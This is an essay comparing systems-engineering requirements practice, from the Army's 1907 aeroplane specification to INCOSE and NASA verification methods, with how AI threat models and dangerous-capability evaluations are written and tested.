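# Testable requirements in systems engineering as a model for AI threat models

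## Requirements, threat models and the question of detail

Systems engineering treats complicated products, such as aircraft, spacecraft, medical devices and large software systems, as wholes. Systems engineers write requirements, which state what a product must do precisely enough that someone can later check the finished product against them. People who study the dangers of advanced AI write something comparable called a threat model, which describes who could use an AI system to do harm or suffer harm from it, by what route and with what result. Developers and governments then test AI models to find out whether that harm is feasible. Whether anyone can build such a test depends a good deal on how the threat model describes the harm.

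The sentence "The model must not provide meaningful help with cyberattacks" is almost impossible to test as written, though few people would disagree with it. It doesn't specify whether the attacker is a teenager or an intelligence service, which attacks count, or how much help is meaningful compared with what the attacker could already find through a search engine. Two testers could settle these points differently, build different tests, and get opposite results from the same model, and both could say they had tested the sentence.

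The U.S. Army Signal Corps' *Signal Corps Specification, No. 486*, dated December 1907, set testable requirements for the Army's first aeroplane. The machine had to carry two people weighing about 350 pounds together, with fuel for 125 miles, and stay in the air for at least an hour. It should reach 40 miles per hour in still air. The Corps would measure speed as an average over a course of more than five miles, flown against the wind and with it, from a flying start. It would reject any machine slower than 36 miles per hour. Between 36 and 44, each mile per hour changed the price by ten percent. The maker had three attempts at the speed test and three at the endurance test, all within thirty days of delivery.

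Orville Wright flew the deciding tests at Fort Myer, Virginia, in July 1909. According to *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (Bradsher, 2019), he flew with a passenger for 1 hour, 12 minutes and 40 seconds. Three days later he flew the speed course at 37.735 miles per hour outbound and 47.431 on the way back, which the Army's board averaged to 42.583. The Army took possession of the aeroplane on 2 August and later paid $25,000, plus a $5,000 bonus for the two full miles per hour above forty.

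Even this wording was ambiguous. The specification required the Corps to average "the time" over the course, but the board averaged the speeds. Averaging the times over two equal legs gives about 42.03 miles per hour, which falls in the same price band as the board's figure. With a slightly stronger wind, the choice of average would have changed the price by $2,500. Another clause is as vague as the sentence about cyberattacks. It says that an intelligent man should be able to become proficient with the machine "within a reasonable length of time," but nobody can say when a machine has failed to meet that requirement.

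### The engineer's terms

The usual reference for the vocabulary of requirements is standard 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE publish jointly. It defines a requirement as a statement that precisely and unambiguously "translates or expresses a need" and its associated constraints and conditions.

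A condition is a measurable circumstance or event under which the requirement applies, such as still air or the weight of two people on board. A constraint is a limit that someone outside the project sets on the product, its design or its development. The Signal Corps ruled out gasbags, for instance, so no bidder could offer an airship. An operational scenario is an imagined sequence of events in which the product interacts with its users and surroundings. The Army's clauses imply one in which soldiers unload the machine from wagons, assemble it in about an hour, take off from a field, come back and land with the machine ready to leave again at once. Engineers use such scenarios to judge whether their requirements make sense, and later to check the product.

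The standard has no separate entry for "need". The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional society, defines a need as an "agreed-to expectation" that a product will do something or have some quality. It defines a requirement in almost the same words, but as an "agreed-to obligation". A need is therefore more than a vague wish, because the stakeholders (everyone with an interest in the product) have agreed on it, but they have not put it in terms that a tester can check. In safety work, the expectation is usually a fear that something will go wrong.

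On that reading, "The model must not provide meaningful help with cyberattacks" is a need worded as a requirement. It also breaks two of INCOSE's wording rules by using a vague adjective and the word "not". Most importantly, it lacks a success criterion, meaning a result fixed in advance that counts as meeting the requirement. The Signal Corps had several: a flight of one hour, a speed of at least 36 miles per hour to avoid rejection, and 40 miles per hour for the full price.

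The standard, *Systems and software engineering*, is being revised. ISO, IEC and IEEE published the first edition in 2011 and replaced it in November 2018 to keep it consistent with two broader standards on the life cycles of systems and software. They confirmed the 2018 edition after a review that ended in April 2025, but have since begun to revise it. DIN, Germany's standards body, gives 16 February 2026 as the start of the work. The comment period on the committee draft closed on 16 April 2026, and in June ISO still listed the third edition at that stage. No later stage has appeared since, so the 2018 text remains in force.

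### Verifying and validating

Engineers use "verify" and "validate" for both the written requirement and the product, so the two words refer to four activities.

Verifying a requirement, in the ISO/IEC/IEEE sense, means examining the statement to confirm that it is well formed, which can be done before the product exists. Validating a requirement means confirming that it describes the system its stakeholders actually want. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of its systems engineering handbook, gives the usual account of the same two activities for products. Verifying a product means proving that it meets each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. Validating it means showing that it does its intended job in its intended environment, under realistic or simulated conditions and with typical users.

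| Activity | INCOSE's question | The Army's aeroplane | A threshold for help with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the requirement | Are the requirements defined correctly? | Reading "a reasonable length of time" and sending the clause back | Checking whether two testers would build the same test from the sentence |
| Validating the requirement | Are we building the right thing? | Asking whether an hour aloft with a passenger is what the Army wants | Asking whether the threshold describes the attacks that people fear |
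| Verifying the product | Did we build it right? | Timing Orville Wright over the measured course | Running the test and comparing the score with the success criterion |
| Validating the product | Did we build the right thing? | Letting army crews use the machine in the field | Finding out whether the released model, among its real users, helps attackers |

Without a qualifier, "verification" usually means verification of the product. This activity also leaves the tidiest record, so a success there is easily mistaken for a wider one. At Fort Myer, Wright took off from a parade ground along a rail, with falling weights to pull the machine forward. Balloons marked the course, and the brothers had waited two days for the wind to drop. The contract allowed all this, but the trial did not show how well the same machine would serve soldiers in rough country.

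An AI model's test score has the same limits. If the threshold describes the wrong ability, even an accurate score can be little help in judging the danger. Writers on AI testing use "validity" to mean that an evaluation measures the ability it is supposed to measure, so a valid test can still measure an ability that is irrelevant to the danger.

### The evaluator's terms

The vocabulary of AI threat models is newer and less settled than that of systems engineering. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), practitioners at the firm Pattern Labs, warn that other papers use the same words for slightly different things. Their own definitions fit the engineering terms fairly well.

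They use "threat modelling" to mean setting out the categories of threat that could arise from AI models with certain abilities. One of their examples is that people with no security background might use AI to build automated attack tools. The harm statement is the sentence or short passage that names the feared harm and its conditions. A risk scenario describes one particular way the threat could come about and fills in outside facts, such as the class of target and the time frame. For example, a talented developer uses a language model to write advanced ransomware quickly, then sells it to several criminals. This is close to what engineers call an operational scenario, except that the scenario's author hopes to stop the user it describes.

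A capability threshold is the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. AI developers use the term for the level at which they say a model would need stronger safeguards. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm.

Gekker and colleagues show how these pieces connect with an example that starts from a threat much like the one in the cyberattack sentence. A decision maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could let software developers with no security expertise attack critical infrastructure. Gekker and colleagues first specify that experts will study the results, and that the decision concerns only the coming year and the decision maker's own jurisdiction. They then narrow the threat to developers who already work for the infrastructure operators. These insiders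 know the target, so the test can largely leave out skill at researching it from outside. They choose "lateral movement" as the critical ability, which means getting from one machine on a network to more important ones while still running malicious code. They propose a threshold of the AI system being able, ten percent of the time, to write code that moves laterally and does damage, such as wiping a server. A tester can try this against the security products that infrastructure operators in that jurisdiction must use.

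A tester could start work on that. The ten percent is a working assumption, and the paper gives no argument for choosing it over five or twenty. It puts more emphasis on when people agree on the threshold. Experts should be able to agree from the results on whether the model is over the threshold, so they need to argue about where to set it while they are designing the test. A dispute at that stage causes far less trouble than one over a finished result.

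Their threshold counts what the system's code does, with no human insider in the test. Many threat models turn instead on uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes the direct way to measure it: give one group the model, give a control group only conventional resources, and take the difference in performance. The answer depends on the comparison baseline, the tools and knowledge that the evaluator assumes the person has anyway. (In systems engineering a "baseline" is something else, a formally approved version of a document or product at a given time.)

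Developers make the most use of threat models and tests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework that specifies in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. Developers then use test results to make decisions about safeguards, release and further development. Some frameworks require a set package of protections for any model that reaches a threshold, while others require the developer to reassess the overall risk with the protections in place. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run tests, and a policy maker might use a result to decide whether a model needs stricter access controls. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, build tests and provide a judgement that does not come from the company selling the model.

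### Showing presence and showing absence

The two fields differ most in what their practitioners usually try to prove. An engineer normally wants to show that a system has a wanted property, such as an aeroplane's ability to fly for an hour with two people in it, whereas a safety evaluator often wants to show that a system lacks a dangerous ability.

The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways developers conclude that a model's risk is acceptably low, and most of them rely on evidence that the model can't do something. The new model may be less capable than one the developer already considers safe without safeguards. It may lack a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work on a biological weapon. Or a test in which novices attempt a simulated attack, with and without the model, may show that the model makes little difference.

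Systems engineers usually test whether a system can do something, while AI developers assessing threats usually want to show that a model can't. There are exceptions in both fields. The Signal Corps wanted a landing without damage that would stop the next flight, and an AI developer testing a safeguard wants to show that it works. Still, the usual difference changes how much a single result matters. INCOSE tells engineers to avoid the phrase "be able to" in a requirement. The full text of the *Guide to Writing Requirements* explains that a system that succeeds once in a hundred tests is, strictly speaking, able to do the thing, but the customer would probably not accept it. If the thing is breaking into a hospital's network, however, an attacker who can let the model try a hundred times may be content with one success.

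Failed tests also mean something different for AI threat models. The Wrights needed one good flight in three tries at the speed test, so three bad flights would have lost them the sale. Three failed attempts by an AI model to write a working attack are much less conclusive, because the tester may have set the test up badly or tried too few times. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution with negative results for similar reasons.

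## Turning a concern into a verifiable requirement

Engineers rarely get from a concern to a requirement in one step. At NASA, they write several intermediate statements, each more specific than the last, and ask the stakeholders to agree to them before writing anything binding. Suppose, for example, that a town's wells run through rock containing arsenic, and residents fear that the tap water will slowly make them ill. The final requirement for this town is adapted from an example in INCOSE's guide.

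| Step | The town's version |
|---|---|
| Need | Residents need drinking water that will not harm them through long exposure to arsenic. |
| Goal | Keep arsenic in the town's water at a level that is safe for a lifetime of drinking. |
| Objective | Bring arsenic below 10 parts per billion at every household tap within two years. |
| Measure of effectiveness | Residents can safely drink from the tap every day of the year. |
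| Measures of performance | Arsenic concentration in the water leaving the treatment plant; volume of water that the plant can treat in a day. |
| Requirement | When supplying the town, the treatment plant shall limit arsenic in the outgoing water to less than 10 parts per billion. |

### Need, goal and objective

NASA's handbook section *Stakeholder Expectations Definition* describes a need as a single statement that "drives everything else". A need identifies the problem and leaves the solution open. "The town needs a filtration plant" would fail as a need because it rules out piping in water from a cleaner source before anyone has considered that option. NASA allows only one need because a project with two may have to trade one off against the other and fail to meet at least one.

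A goal describes what the customer wants the system to do about the need. It doesn't need a number, but people must be able to tell whether the system has achieved it. An objective has a number, or at least a specific target. NASA wants objectives to be measurable, challenging but achievable, and about results rather than methods.

NASA is firm that objectives, like the town's, are not requirements. Objectives help a team write the requirements, which bind the contractor and which engineers use to verify the finished system. The distinction matters here because arsenic at the household tap depends partly on the pipes under the street and the plumbing in people's homes, which the company that builds the treatment plant doesn't control. A fair requirement for that company has to concern the water leaving the plant.

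### Measures of effectiveness and performance

Stakeholders use measures of effectiveness to judge whether a system succeeds. NASA reserves the term for expectations so important that stakeholders will find the system unacceptable if it doesn't meet them. Its glossary describes these measures as typically qualitative or not something engineers can design to directly. For example, an engineer couldn't work out the size of a filter from "residents can safely drink from the tap every day of the year".

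Engineers therefore support the measure of effectiveness with measures of performance, which are quantities that help to ensure it is met if the design achieves them. NASA expects at least two for each measure of effectiveness. The town's plant, for example, needs one for arsenic removal and one for capacity. If it removed the arsenic but treated too little water, people would have to draw on the old wells in a dry summer, and if it had enough capacity but a poor filter, the whole town's supply would contain arsenic. Meeting both measures would still only "help" to ensure safe water, in NASA's wording, so someone has to argue that they are the right ones.

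In slides for an INCOSE meeting, Rohn (2016) lists a rocket's maximum engine thrust, its mass and the payload it can carry to orbit as measures of performance. These describe one particular design, whereas a measure of effectiveness should make sense whichever design the engineers choose.

A measure of effectiveness can still be a number. *Technical Measurement* (Roedler and Jones, 2005), a guide produced jointly by INCOSE and Practical Software and Systems Measurement, gives the example of a fighter aircraft that must deliver 4,000 pounds of ordnance to targets up to 300 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. This measure describes the mission without specifying the aircraft's design. The candidate measures of performance under it include the aircraft's overall weight, rate of fuel burn and total engine thrust. Overall weight is then divided into the weights of the empty aircraft,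 crew, fuel and ordnance. Engineers can track the empty weight through five years of development and act if it rises, because an aircraft that is too heavy may no longer be able to reach a target 300 nautical miles away and return.

Roedler and Jones also treat the 4,000 pounds as flexible. On their illustrative scale, a capacity of 4,000 pounds has a value of 1.00 to the buyer, 4,500 pounds 1.20, 3,500 pounds 0.80, and 3,000 pounds zero. The bombs weigh 500 pounds each, so the buyer could accept carrying one fewer but not two. The buyer sets these values in advance, as the Signal Corps did with the sliding price for its aeroplane.

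In an AI threat model, the feared harm corresponds to the measure of effectiveness, and a test score corresponds to one of the measures of performance. NASA expects two or more measures of performance for each measure of effectiveness, which suggests that a single score will rarely cover a harm. Gekker and colleagues' test of lateral movement, for instance, leaves out how an attacker first gets into the network.

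### The "shall" sentence

The requirement itself is a sentence with "shall" in it. In NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist at the back of the handbook, "shall" marks a requirement, "will" a fact or a declaration of purpose, and "should" a goal. INCOSE sets out the typical sentence form that ISO/IEC/IEEE standard 29148 gives for a functional requirement, which has five parts:

| Part | The town's requirement |
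|---|---|
| Condition | When supplying the town, |
| Subject | the treatment plant |
| Action | shall limit |
| Object | arsenic in the outgoing water |
| Qualifying clause (the limit or constraint on the action) | to less than 10 parts per billion. |

Some organizations put the condition at the end. INCOSE accepts either order as long as a project uses one consistently. It also lists other openings from EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax): "while" for a state the system is in, "where" for an optional feature, and "if … then" for unwanted behaviour.

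The condition and the place of measurement were added for the town, since INCOSE's own arsenic sentence has neither. INCOSE's sentence does come with a rationale, a note explaining where a requirement came from. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the limit at 10 parts per billion after determining that this level or less would protect people from the effects of long-term exposure. A reading of exactly 10 therefore meets the EPA's limit but fails the requirement. Without the rationale, nobody could tell which of the two limits the author meant.

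The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard has separate clauses on the characteristics of individual requirements and of whole sets. INCOSE lists nine characteristics for individual requirements, and the town's project could go wrong if its requirements lack any of them.

| Characteristic | Meaning | How the town could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Without it, the system would fall short of a need | A rule about the colour of the plant's roof |
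| Appropriate | The amount of detail suits the level of the system | The pore size of a filter, in the requirements for the whole plant |
| Unambiguous | All intended readers interpret it the same way | "Arsenic in the water", without specifying before or after treatment |
| Complete | It covers what, how well and under what conditions | An arsenic limit with no figure |
| Singular | It covers one capability, characteristic, constraint or quality | One sentence for arsenic and lead, so that a plant could half pass |
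| Feasible | The project can achieve it within its constraints, at acceptable risk | No arsenic at all, ever |
| Verifiable | Someone can show, to the approving authority's satisfaction, that the system meets it | "Safe" water |
| Correct | It accurately represents the need behind it | 10 parts per million, which is a thousand times too lax |
| Conforming | It follows the organization's approved pattern and style | "Will" in place of "shall" |

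Requirements should also be complete, consistent, feasible, comprehensible, correct and open to validation as a set. INCOSE points out that every requirement in a set can be correct while the set is incomplete. Engineers tend to think first about what they want the system to do in expected conditions, so a complete set takes further analysis of misuse and of how the system could cause a loss. The town's engineers might then notice that their requirements don't cover a worn-out filter, and add: "If the arsenic monitor reads 10 parts per billion or more, then the treatment plant shall stop supplying the town within five minutes." People who write AI threat models begin with misuse and loss, which engineers are most likely to leave until last.

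### Enough detail to verify

INCOSE advises engineers to check verifiability first, because a requirement that nobody can verify will fail on other characteristics too. Its definition of verifiable depends on an approving authority being satisfied with the evidence, so how much detail a requirement needs depends partly on who will judge the result. For example, "less than 10 parts per billion" doesn't settle whether every reading must be under the limit or only the average. One water regulator might care about the average over a year, while another might worry about a single bad week. INCOSE recommends going through the requirements with the people who will do the verification, who are well placed to notice such a gap before the text is final.

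*Requirements Writing Cheat Sheet* (Berenbach, 2019) gives a practical test for when to stop adding detail. If a requirement is fuzzy, the engineers derive further requirements from it until they can specify every test case that the stakeholders would need to see. INCOSE's idea of completeness is similar, since a complete requirement lets someone define the verification method and the success criterion without further explanation. By that standard, the town's requirement still needs a sentence about sampling.

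Several of INCOSE's 42 rules address wording that leaves out detail. Vague terms are the most familiar example. In one case, a flight information system has to display tracking data for "relevant aircraft". This lets the developer decide which aircraft are relevant, although INCOSE regards that as the customer's decision. INCOSE's revision requires the data to be displayed for each aircraft within 20 kilometres of the airfield while the system is in its operating mode. Verbs can be just as vague. A requirement that a system "survive" exposure to some environment could mean that it must keep meeting all its requirements there, or only that it must not fall apart.

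Escape clauses such as "where possible" and "if practicable" are worse, because they can make a requirement optional. If a navigation device has to display the user's location "where there is sufficient space", a developer with a crowded screen can leave the location out and still claim to have complied. Open-ended clauses instead expand the obligation without a measurable limit. INCOSE's example is a requirement that a cash machine display the customer's account number, account balance, "and so on". Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer and the supplier may argue over what "and so on" includes. Under a contract that reimburses the supplier's costs, the supplier can bill for work the buyer never wanted.

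Authors can easily forget to state conditions they know well. A tester can't check a requirement to send an unlock command to each fire door within a set number of milliseconds without knowing when to start timing. INCOSE adds the condition "in the event of" a detected fire, and repeats it in every other requirement that depends on it. Readers may come across a requirement on its own, in a database or a test plan, without the heading or neighbouring sentences that made it clear.

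Making performance measurable usually means giving a number, so "minimum power" becomes "50 watts or less." But a number isn't always enough. INCOSE gives the real example of a marketing department that told its engineers an engine's emissions had to be at least 5 percent below the competition's two years from then. Nobody could test the engine against that requirement, because the competitor's engine hadn't been built yet. INCOSE replaces the comparison with a fixed emissions level.

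Comparisons are acceptable in a need, which comes before a requirement. INCOSE accepts, for example, a need for a medical diagnostic device that is at least as accurate as similar devices on the market. The developers then study the available technology and set a fixed level of accuracy that they think they can reach. Tests of uplift have the same weakness as the marketing department's demand, because the baseline changes whenever attackers get better tools elsewhere. "No more helpful than existing tools" could serve as a need, but a tester has to know which tools are meant, and as of what date.

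NASA's checklist lists words that engineers can't verify, including "easy", "flexible", "adequate", "robust", "fast", "small" and "user-friendly", along with other words ending in "-ly" or "-ize". The list also includes "safe". An engineer who writes "safe" generally has a particular injury or failure in mind and can name it instead.

The right number for a requirement is often unknown when the writing starts. NASA prefers a best estimate to a blank. The author marks the estimate "to be resolved" and records the reason for it, what must happen before it becomes final, who is responsible and the deadline. INCOSE is stricter about the approved version, which should contain no such placeholders except in exceptional circumstances. If one remains, the agreement with the supplier must make clear who will resolve it and when. On a NASA project, Gekker and colleagues' ten percent threshold would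 be recorded with the person responsible for resolving it and a deadline.

### Where detail turns into design

A requirement can also be too detailed. INCOSE has a rule called "solution free", and NASA tells engineers to state what they need, not how to provide it. A requirement to put traffic lights at an intersection, for example, already contains a solution. INCOSE suggests asking "for what purpose?" of any such requirement. Here, pedestrians need to cross and drivers shouldn't have to wait too long, and each need can become a requirement that doesn't specify the equipment. The engineers might then choose a system that detects pedestrians automatically, which a requirement for a button on a pole would have ruled out.

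Removing the solution doesn't guarantee a good requirement. One of INCOSE's improved versions requires the system to stop traffic for the average time a pedestrian takes to cross. A tester could easily verify this with a stopwatch and an agreed figure for the average. But anyone slower than average would still be in the road when the signal ended. INCOSE notes instead that the crossing time may conflict with the limit on how long drivers wait.

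A requirement that dictates the design can also be too easy to pass. An inspector can verify the number of engines on an aircraft by counting them. If the purpose of an extra engine is to keep the aircraft flying after a failure, the requirement should be that the aircraft still meets its operational requirements with one engine out. Verifying this takes a flight with an engine shut down. Similarly, an inspector can confirm that an aircraft has flight instruments even if they don't measure what the pilots need. A threat model that names a single hacking tool has the same defect, because a test for that tool is easy to build and run but is little use against an attacker who picks another one.

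The rule has exceptions. An airworthiness authority may insist on a particular template for a report, or a navy may want a specific weapon system on its new ship. INCOSE accepts these as genuine constraints, as long as the author records the reason.

The right amount of detail also depends on the level at which a requirement is written. INCOSE allows the management of an aircraft company to demand "class-leading comfort", because the developers will turn it into seat dimensions and leg length. In the specification for a seat, the same phrase would leave that work undone. A requirement can also be too detailed for its level. If the requirements for the whole water plant specify the filter's pore size, the reason for the filter may never be recorded, and the engineers responsible for the pumps and pipes may miss their share of the task.

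Excessive precision is another kind of unwanted detail. INCOSE considers a version of the arsenic requirement with a limit of 1 part per trillion, ten thousand times stricter than the EPA's. Measuring so little arsenic might be impossible with current instruments or cost too much, and the EPA's rationale gives no reason to try. INCOSE asks authors to consider whether they would still buy the product if it performed slightly worse and, if so, to write down a range. NASA's checklist has authors consider the worst that could happen if the tolerance doubled or tripled. A looser arsenic limit might do serious harm, but for many other numbers nothing much would happen, and the tight tolerance only adds to the cost of building and testing.

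### Repairing a requirement

One of INCOSE's examples of a faulty requirement is that a pumping station maintain the flow of water at 100 litres per second for 30 minutes. It is faulty even though it has a subject, an action and two numbers with units, and avoids every word on NASA's list.

| Part of the sentence | Trouble | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No opening condition | The requirement might apply to a station that has no power or has received no command | "When in operation," |
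| The station shall maintain the flow of water | None: the subject, action and object are clear | Keep |
| At 100 litres per second | No pump can hold the flow at exactly 100, and no meter could confirm it | "at 100 ± 10 litres per second" |
| For 30 minutes | The station might have to stop after exactly 30 minutes, or be free to run for longer | "for at least 30 minutes" |

INCOSE prints two different versions of its repaired sentence, under two different rules. One requires "greater than 30 minutes" and the other "a minimum of 30 minutes", so a station that ran for exactly 30 minutes would fail the first and pass the second. The second version also omits "per second", so it gives a flow rate in litres, which breaks INCOSE's own rule about units. If experts can make these mistakes in a guide to writing requirements, it is probably worth having a second person read any important sentence.

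INCOSE also lists questions that its corrected requirement leaves open. The 30 minutes could be continuous or a total over a longer period, and there may be too little water at the inlet for the pump to deliver the flow. A fuller version, from which two testers would run much the same test, might read: "When in operation with at least 110 litres per second available at the inlet, the pumping station shall maintain a flow of 90 to 110 litres per second for at least 30 continuous minutes."

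INCOSE's last question is harder to answer. The people who depend on the station may need water for hours or days, and half an hour may have been somebody's guess. The author can't settle this by rewording the requirement and has to go back to the need, which is why a requirement should keep a link to the need it came from. Engineers call this link traceability, and NASA wants it to run in both directions, so that someone who starts from the need can find every requirement that serves it.

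### How engineers use these methods

INCOSE supports its rules mainly with reasoning and pairs of good and bad examples. The examples are persuasive about individual sentences, but they don't measure how much trouble a vague word causes on a real project. INCOSE also lets organizations adapt the rules to the level of abstraction, the stage of the work, and how critical the requirement and the system are. Many rules that are compulsory for requirements are only recommended or optional for needs. Similarly, in an AI threat model, a harm statement meant only to start a discussion can be less precise than one used to decide whether a company releases a model.

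Hooks (1993), in *Writing Good Requirements*, blamed poor requirements mainly on a lack of training or experience in writing good ones. This practitioner's judgement suggests that a list of forbidden words won't solve the problem by itself.

In 2002 the project behind Roedler and Jones's guide surveyed members of two professional groups and other interested people in industry and government about their use of technical measures, and received 31 valid replies. Nearly 80 percent of the respondents had more than five years' experience with such measures. Over two-thirds used measures of effectiveness, half used measures of performance, and nearly all tracked more detailed figures during development, such as the empty weight of an aircraft. The results probably overstate how common these habits were among engineers generally, since the few replies came mostly from experienced people in groups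 that promote measurement. The survey also didn't compare how the respondents' projects turned out, so it can't show that the measures helped.

Roedler and Jones found that companies often don't pass measures of effectiveness down to their subcontractors. A subcontractor can then meet every figure in its contract without knowing what the customer would count as success, and has little chance of noticing if the figures are wrong. An outside evaluator who receives a test specification for an AI model, but not the threat model behind it, is in much the same position.

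## Planning the proof with methods, success criteria and a verification matrix

To verify a requirement, engineers choose a method, define the result that will count as success, and record both in a table called a verification matrix. NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix*, an appendix to its handbook, advises engineers to identify the approach while they are still developing the requirements.

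### Inspection, analysis, demonstration and test

Engineers generally recognise four methods of verification. Inspection, which some companies call examination, means looking at the product or its drawings. Analysis means predicting the result by calculation or simulation. Demonstration means operating the product to see whether it does what it should. Testing means operating it under controlled conditions, with enough measurement to show how well it performs.

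*A Day in the Life of a Verification Requirement* (Scukanec and van Gaasbeek, 2010), a presentation from the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, applies all four to requirements for a generic aircraft. The "units" in its examples are parts that mechanics can swap without sending the aircraft to a workshop.

| Method | Requirement | What the engineers do | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
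| Inspection | Each unit has markings that follow a military standard | Examine the drawings at the supplier's site | Whether the factory will mark the units as drawn |
| Analysis | The aircraft is available for use 97.5 percent of the time | Calculate availability from studies of reliability and repair | Whether the studies assume the right failure rates and repair times |
| Demonstration | Mechanics can replace each unit without removing anything else or moving a cable | Replace every unit on the aircraft | Whether mechanics could do it quickly, or in bad weather |
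| Test | The communications system can reach the ground command | Transmit and receive audio at the frequencies of standard ground radios | Whether it works over distances and terrain outside the test |

Engineers choose a verification method based on what they need to know and what they have available. Inspection suits visible features, such as labels, that they can check without instruments. Demonstration suits functions that either work or don't. Engineers prefer a test when performance has to reach a certain figure, especially if a failure would be serious. They use analysis when the product doesn't exist yet, when ground tests can't reproduce the operating conditions, or when direct measurement would take years.

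A requirement can also need more than one verification method. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek verify the communications system by a test of the integrated hardware and software, and again by a demonstration with production equipment in a representative environment.

### NASA's matrix, column by column

NASA includes only "shall" statements in the matrix and lists each with its own identifier and source. The example in Table D-1 of the handbook has twelve columns. Its sample entry concerns an uplink, which carries data by radio from the ground to a spacecraft or space station. NASA leaves several cells as placeholders for the project to fill in.

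| Column | What the engineers enter | The uplink example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement number | A unique identifier | P-1 |
| Document | The document that contains the requirement | Placeholder |
| Paragraph | The requirement's place in that document | 3.2.1.1, on support for uplinked data |
| "Shall" statement | The text of the requirement | System X shall provide a maximum ground-to-station uplink of a certain size (NASA omits the figure) |
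| Success criteria | The results that count as meeting it | System X locks on to the signal at the lowest and highest permitted data rates, and at the lowest and highest permitted frequencies |
| Method | Inspection, analysis, demonstration or test | Test |
| Facility or laboratory | Where the work takes place | Placeholder |
| Phase | The stage of the project, by number | 5, the formal functional check of the whole system |
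| Acceptance requirement? | Whether each unit must also pass this check when it is first accepted | Placeholder |
| Preflight acceptance? | Whether engineers repeat the check before flight | Placeholder |
| Performing organization | Who carries out the verification | Placeholder |
| Results | The documents that contain the evidence | Reference to a test record |

The "shall" statement covers the size of the uplink but not its frequency. Whoever wrote the success criteria had to add frequency, because a receiver that can't follow the signal across its permitted frequencies won't deliver any data. They also had to decide where in each range to test. Testing at both ends makes sense if trouble is most likely there.

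The criteria still don't specify whether System X must handle the highest data rate and the lowest frequency at the same time. They also require only that it lock on to the signal, and a receiver can do that and still get some of the data wrong. An engineer who cared about either point would need to add another criterion.

The two acceptance columns distinguish testing the design from testing each copy of it. A successful test of one radio can show that the design works, but the next radio off the production line might have a bad joint. An AI developer similarly has to decide whether each updated version of a model needs a repeat evaluation, and a matrix would record that decision.

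### Why naming a method is not enough

A team can fill in the method column quickly. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek complain that projects often treat an entry there as enough evidence that a requirement is verifiable. The requirements engineers put a cross under "test", consider the matrix finished, and leave the rest to the test organization. The testers then have to work out what the requirement meant, perhaps after the project has ordered its laboratories and equipment.

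Naming a method is "necessary, but not sufficient", in their words. They want a separate verification requirement for each planned check, agreed with the customer and printed in the same specification as the product requirement. It has to answer five questions:

- What is the purpose of this verification?
- What method will the engineers use, and in what circumstances, such as a laboratory or a flight test?
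- What are the environmental conditions?
- Does the check need any special conditions, such as a particular configuration of the product?
- What results do the engineers expect?

The last answer supplies the success criteria. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek consider a product requirement incomplete until its verification requirements exist. They also insist that a test or demonstration directly satisfies the verification requirement, not the product requirement. If the verification requirement leaves out an important condition, the product can pass every planned check and still not meet the product requirement.

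Their example of operational availability shows how much work the five questions can involve. The product requirement is an operational availability of 97.5 percent at "IOC", or initial operational capability, the point at which the first users can put the product into service. Operational availability is the share of time for which the product is ready for use:

availability = time ready for use ÷ (time ready for use + time out of service)

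If an aircraft runs for an average of 390 hours between maintenance periods and is then out of service for an average of 10 hours, its availability is 390 ÷ 400, or 97.5 percent. That allows about nine days out of service a year.

The requirement has a number and a date, and an engineer could put a cross under "analysis" without hesitation. But the answer will depend on how hard the users fly the aircraft, and on whether time spent waiting for a spare part or a mechanic counts. The verification requirement settles most of this:

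| Question | Scukanec and van Gaasbeek's answer for availability |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To show that the product will be available often enough |
| Method | Analysis, using the contractor's reliability and maintainability studies, which the government must accredit |
| Environment | The operational environment, with the product's support equipment and personnel |
| Special conditions | The missions described in a named report |
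| Success criterion | Availability of at least 97.5 percent across all missions |

The verification requirement is two unlabelled sentences, so the division into five parts is approximate. It settles several points that the product requirement left open. "97.5%" becomes "at least 97.5%". A report defines the missions, so the contractor can't choose an easy set. The contractor's studies also need the government's acceptance, which leaves less room to dispute the arithmetic later.

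Even this version is ambiguous, because "across all missions" might mean that every kind of mission must reach 97.5 percent, or only that the average must. Nine missions at 99 percent and a tenth at 84 percent average exactly 97.5, so the aircraft could meet the second reading while falling far short on one mission. The verification requirement also drops the reference to initial operational capability, although availability may well be lower at that stage, when the mechanics are new to the aircraft.

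The communications example is less finished. One verification requirement calls for a demonstration at "TBD distances in the TBD terrain environment", where TBD stands for "to be determined", so nobody could use it to pass or fail the system. The blanks are still useful because the author can see from them exactly what to find out, whereas the original requirement, for a system capable of communicating with the ground command, had no blanks and looked complete.

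An author can therefore test whether a statement is complete, in INCOSE's sense, by trying to plan the check. The statement has enough detail if the five answers follow from it and the documents it refers to. If the planner has to invent an answer, the author should either supply one or approve the planner's. One of Scukanec and van Gaasbeek's good requirements leaves the planner almost nothing to invent: an aircraft must carry 400 passengers, a crew of 24, their luggage and 20 tons of cargo for 8,000 nautical miles in 17.5 hours, in still air and at temperatures 20 degrees above the standard atmosphere. For "meaningful help with cyberattacks", the planner would have to invent almost everything except the method.

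Scukanec and van Gaasbeek argue that early planning costs relatively little and prevents expensive rework, because special facilities and tools take a long time to build. They base this on lessons from many programmes but give no figures. Part of their argument is logical and holds whatever the savings are. A tester can't run a check without conditions and a criterion, so somebody has to choose them eventually.

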